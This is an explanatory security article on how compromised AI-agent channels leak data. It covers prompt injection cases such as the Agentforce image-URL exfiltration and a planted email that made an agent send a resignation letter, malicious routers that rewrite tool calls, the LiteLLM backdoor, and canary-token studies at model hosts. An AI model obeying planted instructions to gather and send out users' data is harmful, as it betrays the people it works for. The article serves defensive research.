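# How AI agents in a compromised channel can silently collect credentials, private messages, payment data and identity documents

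## What an agent in the channel can see and take

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions for a user. People connect agents to the mailboxes, shared files, chat accounts and logged-in browser sessions where they work. The data passes from the service that holds it to the agent, and from the agent to the company that runs the model, often through other software in between. A channel here means any path that carries a user's data to another person, a service or a model. A channel is compromised when a party the user has not authorised can read or steer some component of it. Harvesting means collecting sensitive data in transit, or within reach, without its owner's knowledge. Exfiltration means moving the collected data to a place the attacker can read.

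Thieves stole data in transit long before AI agents existed, but an agent can expose more kinds of data at once. A single agent may handle the user's mail, bank page and passport scan within a few minutes, all as readable text on its way to a model that someone else operates.

### One mailbox, one invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the week's mail and pay a plumber's invoice. The agent works in a loop, which *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The agent software calls the model and lists the available tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request such as "open this message". The software executes the call and sends the result back to the model, and the loop repeats. Whatever a tool returns therefore becomes part of a request to the model, and it usually stays in later requests too, because the software sends the conversation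 so far each time.

An agent asked to sort a user's mail and pay a plumber's invoice sees more than the one invoice the user had in mind. It has to open the mail to sort it, and an ordinary week's messages might include a password-reset link, a six-digit sign-in code, a letter from a clinic, a quarrel with a relative and the passport scan that a landlord wanted. The invoice contains the plumber's bank details. To pay it, the agent opens a banking or checkout page where the user is already logged in, and that page shows balances, past payments and perhaps a card number.

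OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly lists emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages as material the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas may encounter. A successful attack could do about as much damage as the user could, including forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in the cloud.

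The data usually passes through two more pieces of software, a connector and a router. A connector gives the agent access to a service such as email. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to models. A router, or relay, receives the agent's requests and forwards them to a model provider. Developers like routers because they can use many providers with one address, one key and one bill. A growing share of working agent traffic now crosses at least one such intermediary, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). The sign-in code in our example may therefore pass through the mail service, the connector, the agent, the router and the model provider before the user reads it.

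AI assistants can send a good deal of data to outside servers even when they work as designed. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) audited the network traffic of the ten most popular AI assistant extensions for web browsers. The assistants sent page content to their makers' servers, often the full page and sometimes what the user had typed into a form, including from pages with health information or a social security number. Some also sent the user's prompts to outside trackers such as Google Analytics. The products have probably changed since early 2025, but the audit gives a fair idea of how much data an intermediary may hold before anyone attacks it.

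### Where encryption stops

Nearly all of this traffic is encrypted with transport layer security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a browser. TLS protects data as it travels between two endpoints, so someone who taps the line sees only scrambled data. It doesn't protect data at an endpoint, because the software there must decrypt the data to use it.

A router ends the user's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider, so each connection is secure, but the router holds the full text unencrypted in its memory. Xie and colleagues list the contents as prompts, the outputs of the agent's tools, any credentials in the traffic, and the model's replies. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the user's software and the model, so the agent cannot tell whether it received the provider's exact reply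 or a substitute. A connector that runs on its maker's server is in the same position, and so is the model provider, which has to read a prompt to answer it.

None of this is specific to AI. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), the current standard for the web's basic protocol, warns that "intermediaries are no more trustworthy than the people and policies under which they operate", and adds that the protocol cannot solve the problem. It also warns that many servers and proxies log web addresses, so a secret inside an address, such as the one in a password-reset link, may remain in the logs after the visit. It further warns that client software typically keeps login information indefinitely. These last two risks matter more when an agent does the browsing.

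Data can also leak from an endpoint without an attacker in the channel. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in open-source software behind ChatGPT that exposed active users' names, email addresses, payment addresses and card details.

### Four categories of data

The kinds of stolen data differ in how much harm they cause and for how long. Credentials are anything that proves to a computer who is making a request. They include passwords, API keys (long strings that let a program use a service on someone's account), session cookies (tokens that a site stores in the browser after login and then accepts in place of the password) and one-time codes.

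| Category | Where an agent meets it | What a thief can do with it | Can the owner revoke it? | How easily software recognises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Reset emails, sign-in messages, configuration files, logged-in browser sessions | Sign in as the user, run up bills, reach more data | Yes, and fast, once the owner knows; one-time codes usually lapse within minutes | API keys: easily, as many start with a fixed prefix. Passwords: poorly, unless a label stands beside them |
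| Private messages | Mailboxes, chats, shared documents | Blackmail, impersonate a correspondent, time a fraud to a real deal | No | Poorly; they have no fixed pattern |
| Payment data | Checkout forms, invoices, receipts, banking pages | Buy goods, or divert a payment with a forged invoice | Cards yes; bank account numbers only with trouble | Card numbers: easily, by length, leading digits and check digit |
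| Identity documents | Attachments, cloud folders, applications to banks and landlords | Open accounts or borrow in the owner's name | In part; the issuer can cancel a passport, but the name, birth date and face stay the same | Passport code lines: easily, once software has turned the scan into text. Other documents vary |

Software can compute a check digit from the other digits in a number, originally to catch typing errors. For a card number, it works from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. A random string of digits passes one time in ten, so a log with 1,000 sixteen-digit order numbers would produce about 100 false card numbers on this test alone. A scanner therefore also checks the leading digits. The code lines at the bottom of a passport's photo page work in a similar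 way. Software multiplies the characters by 7, 3 and 1 in rotation (letters count as 10 to 35), adds the results, and keeps the last digit of the sum. The passport number, birth date and expiry date each have their own check digit, and random text would pass all three checks about once in a thousand tries.

Someone who controls a router can use ordinary pattern matching to extract keys and card numbers from large volumes of traffic. A company can search its outgoing traffic for the same patterns, which is how data loss prevention software detects much of the sensitive data it finds. Pattern matching doesn't work as well for private messages, which a person or a language model must read for meaning.

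A stolen API key becomes useless once its owner learns of the theft and cancels it, so fast detection undoes much of the damage. Nobody can revoke a stolen message, so a control has to stop it before it leaves, which is difficult because messages are the category of data that software recognises worst.

### The stages of a theft

Silent collection has five stages: position, access, selection, exit and use. The attacker first needs a position, such as control of a router or connector, or text placed where the agent will read it. Access follows when the user's data comes within reach of that position. Selection separates the valuable data from the rest, which is most of what an agent handles. In the exit stage, the data moves to a place the attacker can read. Finally, the attacker uses the data to sign in or spend money, or sells it.

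*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and describes a longer sequence of six stages, from the insertion of malicious content to detection and recovery. The sequence covers sabotage as well as theft. The paper's finding that insertion and activation can happen far apart in time and in different components applies directly here. For example, a planted email may wait in the inbox until the user asks for a summary. Later in the sequence, a thief can hold a working key for months before using it.

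The user may see nothing at any of the five stages. Copying leaves the original where it was. Access raises no alarm, because the user asked the agent to read the mail. The agent acts with permissions that the user granted, so the mail service records access by an approved application and the bank records the customer's own session. Zenity Labs, the research group of a security vendor, calls an agent "an automated insider with your permissions". The agent also completes its tasks, so the mail is sorted into folders and the plumber gets paid. The first visible sign may be a strange login weeks later, with nothing to connect it to the agent.

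In a demonstration, OpenAI researchers placed a malicious email in a test inbox, and an agent asked to draft an out-of-office reply instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. A user would find out about that fairly soon. But an attacker who only wants a copy of the inbox has good reason to let the out-of-office reply go out as expected, so that the user doesn't suspect anything.

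In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full inputs and outputs and every tool call. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably need several tries. But a log this complete also contains every secret the agent has read, so it needs protection too.

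### Four situations

Whoever controls an intermediary, such as a router, can read the traffic passing through it. That may be a dishonest operator or someone who has broken into an honest operator's machine. They can then select data and send it elsewhere from the intermediary's own computer, after it has legitimately left the user's. A company monitoring its outgoing traffic sees only an agent sending an ordinary request to an approved address, because the stolen data is not sent from the company's network a second time.

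**A connector is malicious.** The thief writes or alters a tool and waits for people to adopt it. *MalTool* (2026) gives three conditions for the attack to succeed: users install the tool, the agent selects it for a task, and the code contains the malicious behaviour. The thief doesn't need to break in at the moment of theft, because the agent calls the tool when it fits the task. For example, a mail connector can sort mail perfectly while also copying it.

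Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads, such as an email, a shared document or a web page, that the agent obeys as if it were an instruction. The attacker controls only that text, and every component works as its maker intended. The agent itself selects the data and sends it out through its own tools.

**An attacker directs the agent** by supplying its task. *Double agents* presents a demonstration that Walston built for the security company Red Canary using ChatGPT's agent mode, which browses the web from a hosted machine. The victim opens a shared prompt that presents the agent as an employer's official assistant. The agent leads the victim to a fake login page, describes it as the company's portal and hands over control of the browser so that the victim can type a password. Because the browser runs on that hosted machine, the employer's blocks on known phishing sites probably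 don't apply. Walston puts more trust in controls at the login itself, such as a rule that accepts sign-ins only from verified devices. The demonstration was a proof of concept with visible warning signs, including the prompt and the page's real address. This situation also includes malicious software that starts an AI tool already on the victim's computer.

The distinctions matter because a defense against one attack may not work against another. Training a model to ignore planted instructions does not stop a router from copying the conversation, and a router that cannot read the traffic will still deliver a malicious email.

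### The lethal trifecta

An agent can obey planted text without losing any data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) named three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, fetch the private data it asks for, and send that data out. Email alone can provide all three, since a mailbox holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and an agent with permission to send email can reply.

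The condition matters because models do not reliably tell whose instructions they are reading. Software joins the user's request and the stranger's email into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the typed text as a value, which the database engine then never executes. Text given to a language model can't be marked this way, because the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can persuade to use its privileges.

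One case in Willison's collection *41 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* has all three parts. Sasi Levi and the firm Noma Security reported in 2025 an attack on Agentforce, the agent product of the business-software company Salesforce. An outsider filled in a public contact form, and the text was saved in the customer database. When an employee asked the agent about that entry, the agent read the planted text, gathered customers' email addresses and put them into the URL of an image in its answer. Loading the image sent the email addresses out. Salesforce limited where images could come from, but its approved list still contained a domain whose registration had lapsed, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

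People disagree about how much of this problem better models can fix. OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find new injections, then trains the agent to resist them. It expects the risk to keep falling but doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. Some vendors advertise protection against 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. OpenAI and Willison can both be right, because a lower attack success rate helps a user who meets the occasional malicious page much more than one whose attacker can send a hundred variants of the same email. The published evidence on defences is thin. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard in the literature, and researchers had directly assessed only 278 of them.

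Willison advises removing one of the three capabilities, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. But handling the plumber's invoice requires all three, because the agent has to access the private mailbox, read a document that someone else wrote, and make a payment, which is itself a message to the outside world. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under that rule, an agent that has read the plumber's email may draft the payment, but somebody else has to approve it.

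## A test of 428 routers between agents and their models

Limiting an agent's privileges after it reads a stranger's email does not stop a router from receiving the whole conversation. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published the first systematic study of how routers abuse this access. They tested 428 routers and found that nine altered the commands models sent back to the agent. Seventeen received planted cloud credentials that were later used, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

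### Why developers use routers

Besides offering one address and one bill, a router can switch to a second model when the first is down and spread requests across several accounts. LiteLLM, a free program that companies run on their own servers, is the most popular open-source router. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* puts its downloads from one software repository at more than 240 million. Adding a router usually takes one change in the agent's settings. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 popular applications where a user might want to choose the model service, and 23 accepted the user's own key or a custom address.

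Other people buy from resellers because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time of writing. Buyers may not get the model they pay for. The researchers checked 24 endpoints from three resellers by comparing their answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. Willison (2026) describes relays in this market that spread requests over a pool of API credentials, and warns that people in the market can now profit from any unprotected endpoint they find.

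### Chained routers

After decrypting a request, a router opens a second TLS session to send it on, and that session may lead to another router instead of the provider. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a close reading of Liu and colleagues' paper, repeats their example of a developer who buys access on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The seller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, the aggregator sends the traffic through the commercial service OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes it to the company that runs the model. All three intermediaries can read the text, but the developer's software has only the first one's address. A developer can therefore vet the seller without knowing how many other routers handle the traffic. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that if one router changes a command, the others cannot detect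 it.

### How the test worked

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. For each router, they registered an account, obtained a key and connected a coding agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful commands can do no real damage. They gave the agent programming tasks that call for shell commands, package installations and file changes. They executed every tool call the router returned and recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent reviewed anything suspicious and classified it as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

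The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controls. To detect theft, they sent canary tokens through the routers. These are fake secrets that raise an alert when someone uses them, in this case credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. A router counted as stealing if a credential that had passed through it later produced activity at AWS. The researchers also planted the private key to a wallet holding a little Ethereum, a cryptocurrency.

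| Result | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered a tool call into an attacker's command or package | 1 | 8 |
| Planted AWS credential used after crossing the router | 0 | 17 |
| Planted Ethereum wallet emptied | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50, so at least one thief took a small sum rather than waiting for a larger one. The AWS count is probably too low, because a thief who saves a key for later triggers no alert during the test. An alert also doesn't prove that the tested router's operator used the key, since any router further along the chain could have read it.

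None of the 28 paid routers set off an AWS alert, but the sample is too small to show that paying makes users safer. About 4% of the free routers set off an alert. If paid routers did so at the same rate, a random sample of 28 would still produce no alerts about 30% of the time.

Two of the free routers altered commands only under certain conditions, so a short test would have passed them.

### A leaked key and weak relays

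Users can lose data even when the router's operator means no harm. Liu and colleagues showed this with two further experiments. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators frequent. Strangers used it to run 100 million tokens through OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At least one session contained several other credentials. According to Crosley, the researchers could not always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a relay chain had reused the key. But whoever holds a reused key can see the traffic sent with it, so a router that runs on stolen keys may expose its customers' data to whoever else holds those keys.

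In the second experiment, the researchers set up decoy relays with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people then built the decoys into working relay routes, which brought in about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of real users' prompts and replies. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and the sessions contained 99 credentials. The users had configured only the first router on their route and could not have known that their traffic also passed through the decoys.

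In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), the agent executed tool calls without asking for approval. The researchers could have altered a command in any session, and in those 401 the user would not have been asked to approve it. They kept only aggregate data and salted hashes, which are scrambled fingerprints of the original data.

### Copying and altering

Altering a tool call leaves evidence, because the command that reaches the agent differs from the one the model wrote, and running it does something on the user's computer that a sandbox or a careful user might notice. A router can normally read only what the agent sends through it, but an altered command can make the agent's computer send out files that were never part of the conversation.

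Copying leaves no such evidence. The router forwards each request and reply unchanged, so the agent receives the same answer it would get from a router that kept no copy. The router stores its copy on the operator's computer, which the client cannot inspect.

Canary tokens detect some of this theft because using a credential leaves a record at the service that issued it, but reading a private message leaves no record anywhere. The count of 17 routers therefore covers only stolen credentials. Nobody knows how many of the 428 kept their users' mail, contracts or passport scans, and no client-side test could reveal it.

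### How far the results reach

Liu and colleagues tested routers from the cheap end of the market. Most came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were built on two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api. The study left out enterprise and invitation-only services, and it mentions LiteLLM and OpenRouter but tested neither. The 2% rate of altered commands it found is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for a large company's own gateway.

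In a later test of different services, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses from 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. But these relays had English interfaces, public prices and payment by card or PayPal, and the test requests contained no credentials or long agent sessions that might attract a thief. The sample was also small. If 2% of such relays altered commands, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two times in three.

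Wu and colleagues did find other irregularities. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, which is a good reason for the user's own software to enforce that setting. In the second round, 11 to 18 days later, none did. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The researchers could not tell whether these relays had added hidden text to the prompt or inflated the count. They say their method cannot detect whether a relay stores conversations or misuses keys, because a relay that does so can still return correct answers.

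### Hosting a router

A company that distrusts resellers can run its own router. This removes the reseller from the path, but it also puts the company's provider keys and all its agent traffic in one program, which makes that program a good target for attackers.

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The code stole credentials and installed a backdoor, according to Schaumann's (2026) notice to a security mailing list, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have exposed the attack, because the attackers had added the malicious code only to the packages on PyPI, according to researchers at Endor Labs and JFrog cited in VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials*.

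According to Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon*, the first bad version appeared at 10:39 UTC and the second at 10:52. Researchers at FutureSearch found the malware at 11:48 because a bug had made it launch so many copies of itself that their system crashed. A more careful attacker would probably have had more than 69 minutes before being discovered.

Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Liu and colleagues blame dependency confusion, which means tricking an installer into fetching the wrong package. Crosley and Integrity360 describe a stolen PyPI publishing token, and Crosley traces its theft to an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. A stolen token better explains why both bad versions appeared under LiteLLM's own name. The security company Sonatype advised anyone who had installed them to remove the package and replace every credential the malware could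 have reached, including cloud tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. In many cases it recommended rebuilding the machine, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

Ordinary flaws in the software can expose the same keys. On 1 October 2026 a public database of Python vulnerabilities added eleven entries for LiteLLM, most of which had been public elsewhere since June. Crosley considers CVE-2026-84377 the most urgent. LiteLLM gives each user a LiteLLM key without revealing the provider keys. The flaw let any user with a valid LiteLLM key redirect a request, with the company's provider key attached, to a server of their choosing. LiteLLM checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete. None of the eleven entries applies to version 1.97.0 or later.

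Crosley recommends upgrading first. If anyone untrusted held a LiteLLM key while the company was running an affected version, it should also replace its provider keys and search the logs for connections to unfamiliar servers. An egress control, which limits where a system can send data, would be a sensible second barrier. A router needs to reach only a few providers and internal services, so a firewall can block everything else, including the thief's server.

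### Three checks on the client's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can install without help from the router or the provider. The first is an allowlist gate, which blocks shell commands that download from an unlisted domain or install an unlisted package. The second is anomaly screening, which scores each returned tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns. The third is a log to which the software can only add entries. Each entry records the request, the response, the router's address and a hash of the raw response, and takes up about 1.26 kilobytes.

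| | Allowlist gate | Anomaly screening | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered command | 100% blocked | 89.0% flagged | Recorded |
| Substituted package | 100% blocked | 50.0% flagged | Recorded |
| Alteration that depends on a trigger | Not measured | 50.9% flagged | Recorded |
| False alarms on harmless calls | 1.0% | 6.7% | None |
| Copied traffic | No effect | No effect | Shows afterwards what the router could read |

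The gate performed very well on synthetic examples that the researchers generated themselves, but an attacker who knew about it got past it in every sample of a simple follow-up test.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports a harder trial, which used 400 malicious tool calls written for the test and inserted each one into three recorded programming tasks. A quarter of the calls were designed to steal private data. An allowlist of domains and packages stopped only 31% to 44% of the 400. The two results are compatible, because the 400 calls included sabotage such as planted bugs, which an allowlist can't stop because it requires no unlisted domain or package.

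Four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, blocked none of the inserted calls with their built-in settings. Some of those settings include an automatic review by a model, but the review request went through the same router. When the researchers gave Claude Code a separate reviewer with a direct connection to its provider, it stopped between 39% and 64% of the inserted calls. However, between 9% and 53% of the calls it blocked were harmless, depending on the reviewer. A user would have had little reason to suspect anything, since the insertions lowered the agent's success rate on its tasks by only 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model.

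Anomaly screening detects 89% of altered tool calls, but it also flags 6.7% of harmless ones, so most of its alerts are false when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 tool calls and a router alters 100 of them. The screen would flag 89 of the altered calls and 6,693 of the harmless ones. Only about 1.3% of the alerts would be real, and someone would have to review about 76 alerts to find each attack.

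Making the screen less sensitive doesn't solve this. With the false-alarm rate held to 1%, the screen caught 43.5% of altered commands in the researchers' test. In the example, about 44 of the 1,043 alerts (4.2%) would be real, and more than half of the attacks would go through. The researchers recommend using the screen to decide which calls to review first.

Canary tokens, fake keys that trigger an alert when someone uses them, largely avoid this problem. Nobody has an honest reason to use a fake key, so nearly every alert deserves attention, however rare theft is. A company could place one in the files its agents read. The company gets an alert only if the thief tries that key, and by then the thief may have the real ones too.

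The log then shows which sessions crossed the router and therefore which credentials to cancel. Crosley advises removing secrets from the entries before saving them and storing the log where the router cannot reach it. The client can't detect copying, so sending less through the router is better protection. An agent can use credentials with narrow permissions, and the user can keep credentials out of prompts and files wherever possible. A direct connection to the provider avoids the router.

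### Signed responses

A signature from the provider could prove that a tool call came from the model, which none of the three checks can do. Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign the model's name, the tool's name, its arguments, the reason the model stopped and a random number that the client sent with the request. The user's software would check the signature before executing anything. A router that changed the command would invalidate the signature, and the random number would prevent it from reusing an old reply. Email already has a similar system, DKIM, in which the sender's mail server signs messages so that relays cannot alter them unnoticed.

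Honest routers also change replies, for instance by converting them from one provider's format to another's. Luo and colleagues therefore designed a scheme called sign-c, which signs only the parts of a reply that cause an action, in a standard form that survives harmless reformatting. The user's software also keeps a record of which routes should carry signatures, so a router can't avoid the check by removing them. On a working installation of new-api, sign-c rejected every tampered response and no legitimate ones, and added 0.0167% to the time a model takes to answer.

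Signing the reply does not keep messages secret. The router reads the prompt and every credential in it before the provider signs the reply, and it can read the signed reply too. Luo and colleagues therefore offer an optional layer that encrypts the body of each message and leaves readable only the fields a router needs for forwarding. This would prevent the router from copying the body, but like the signatures, it needs the provider's support.

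Providers have built only parts of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a signature that Anthropic attaches to Claude's reasoning, which lets Anthropic's service recognise the text when a client sends it back. OpenAI can force a tool call to follow a fixed structure but doesn't sign it, and Amazon Bedrock keeps audit logs but doesn't sign individual calls.

### Sealing the router

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS (June 2026), a router that needs no cooperation from the provider. It processes readable text only inside an attested enclave, a hardware-isolated program whose exact code a remote party can verify before sending it data. The operator's computer handles accounts, scheduling and billing without access to the conversation.

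The user obtains the enclave's published source code, reviews it and builds it. The build produces a measurement, a hash that identifies the exact program. When a session starts, software on the user's computer requests a statement from the enclave, signed by the hardware. The statement contains the measurement of the running code, a fresh random number and a fingerprint of the certificate for this connection. The user's software sends nothing further unless all three match.

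After this check, the enclave decrypts the request and queries the operator's computer for the account to use. The operator can name a provider but can't supply an address, because the permitted addresses are part of the measured program. The enclave forwards the request and the reply without changing either body, and sends the operator only token counts, status and timing. In the researchers' tests, all the attacks that worked on an ordinary router failed on AEGIS, and a recording of the operator's side of the network contained only encrypted data.

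The user has to trust the hardware, in this case Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and its signing keys. The design doesn't protect against physical attacks on the chip or attacks that infer secrets from its behaviour. The user must also trust the review of the code, since a hardware signature proves which program is running but doesn't show whether that program is trustworthy. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make that review feasible. In a small trial with ten planted flaws, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The enclave also accepts any certificate that a public certificate authority has issued in the provider's name, so an attacker with a fraudulent certificate could impersonate the provider.

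Xie and colleagues also assume that the provider is honest. The provider still reads everything, so AEGIS gives no protection against theft at the company that runs the model. AEGIS also doesn't fully solve the problem of chained routers. One of the three services in the prototype is OpenRouter, itself a router, where the text becomes readable again. The researchers suggest that AEGIS could require an attested enclave at the next router too, but the prototype doesn't do this yet.

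AEGIS is fast enough for ordinary use. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, while the model took about a second to answer. The same forwarding code took 3.7 milliseconds without an enclave, so the enclave accounts for 2.0 milliseconds of the delay. Large requests took longer, with 52 milliseconds for 1 megabyte and 183 for 4 megabytes. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds.

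The fixed list of addresses is open to dispute. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) argues that a useful gateway cannot fix every routing choice in one measured program. It proposes an enclave that chooses among routes the client has permitted, then signs a record of the one it took. This gives the operator more flexibility, but the enclave has to do more, so its users have more code to check. Using the same method for both, Xie and colleagues counted 10,434 lines of code in the nearest open-source enclave gateway and 1,236 in AEGIS.

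### What length and timing reveal

Although encryption hides the content of messages, the operator of an AEGIS router still sees the size and timing of every request and reply, along with the customer's account, the chosen provider and the number of tokens. This exposure matters most for replies that arrive piece by piece, as most chat replies do. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research in which an observer recovered the length of each token from the encrypted pieces and reconstructed text from the sequence of lengths. A router operator is well placed to do this, because all the traffic passes through its machine and it can use its own accounts to collect training examples. Padding every piece to the same size would hide the lengths, but AEGIS doesn't do so yet.

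Traffic patterns can also show which agent someone uses. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 hosted agents. An agent that searches the web, waits for a tool and then writes a summary produces different bursts and pauses from one that draws a picture. When choosing among those 50 agents, a classifier given only packet counts and data volumes was right 86.7% of the time.

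The researchers then inferred people's occupations from the agents they used. For simulated users in occupations that use language models heavily, the classifier's top three guesses included the correct occupational group, out of 12, 73.9% of the time. Three random guesses would succeed 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. In a trial based on the preferences of 49 real users, the rate was 69.1%. These results concern the connection between a user and a hosted agent rather than the one through a router, but the operator of a sealed router sees the same kind of information and already knows which account each request belongs to.

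## Two million planted secrets and the theft of prompts at model hosts

A sealed router still has to deliver the prompt to whoever runs the model. That is often an inference provider, or model host, which runs other developers' models on its own servers and sells access to them. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, wanted to know who reads prompts after they leave the customer. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own fake secrets, and the team waited for someone to use them. On 19 November, Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that three providers had intruders in their systems and that some companies had ignored customers' privacy settings.

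The main setting in question is zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing them.

### One secret per request

The secrets included AWS keys tied to an empty account, passwords, web addresses, hostnames and references to private code repositories. Each secret went into only one prompt to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it, according to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*.

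The researchers use each secret only once, which lets them trace a leak. If they send one key to host A and a different key to host B, a login with host A's key means that someone read the prompt sent to host A. If both hosts had received the same key, the leak could have been at either.

One login still identifies only a route, because every router and reseller on the way to the host can also read the prompt. The researchers could narrow this down by comparing routes. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, notes that automated visitors returned to planted links two or three days after a request regardless of which router had carried it, so the routers were probably not the source of the theft. The team traced about 2,000 routes, but several hundred ran through a system that nobody could identify, so comparing routes doesn't always reveal who stole the prompt.

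### Intruders at three hosts

Attackers were stealing data from at least three hosts, none of which knew until the researchers told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). One attacker seems to have broken into two of the hosts, because someone used secrets from both on the same rented server.

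The largest theft happened during a few short windows in late October. The thief copied every request the researchers sent to that host in those windows, and these requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. Some of the keys came from requests the host had rejected before any model ran, so the thief was probably copying traffic as it entered the host's systems.

The thief tried some keys within hours. Whoever held them listed stored files, searched the AWS services where companies keep other secrets, and tried to create new users to keep access after the owner cancelled the key. AWS received tens of thousands of calls made with the planted keys. On 1 November the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, to check that the keys still worked. Dragos advises companies to watch their logs for two names the tool uses, artex-agent and artex-judge-r121. Dragos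 had not found either name on any public list.

The account behind these keys was empty, so the thief gained nothing from them. But the hosts processed the bait alongside real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). In the two smaller breaches, the stolen requests included some marked ZDR (zero data retention).

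### Sellers who read their logs

Other people read prompts without breaking into anything. One inference marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, so some sellers listed models cheaply, switched on request logging and read what arrived. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac on home broadband in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand, then tested several of the AWS keys from the same computer.

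The researchers had sent one of those keys through a different router, whose operator was forwarding some traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Customers who avoided the marketplace could therefore have had their traffic sent there anyway. Dragos recommends avoiding reseller marketplaces altogether, partly because some of the cheap capacity runs on stolen keys (Cornelißen 2026, *Dragos*).

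### Links opened days later

One Chinese AI lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that the researchers sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so these settings gave no visible protection. The lab's systems also opened links in prompts sent to US hosts that resell its models, so prompts were reaching the lab even when the customer had dealt only with a US company.

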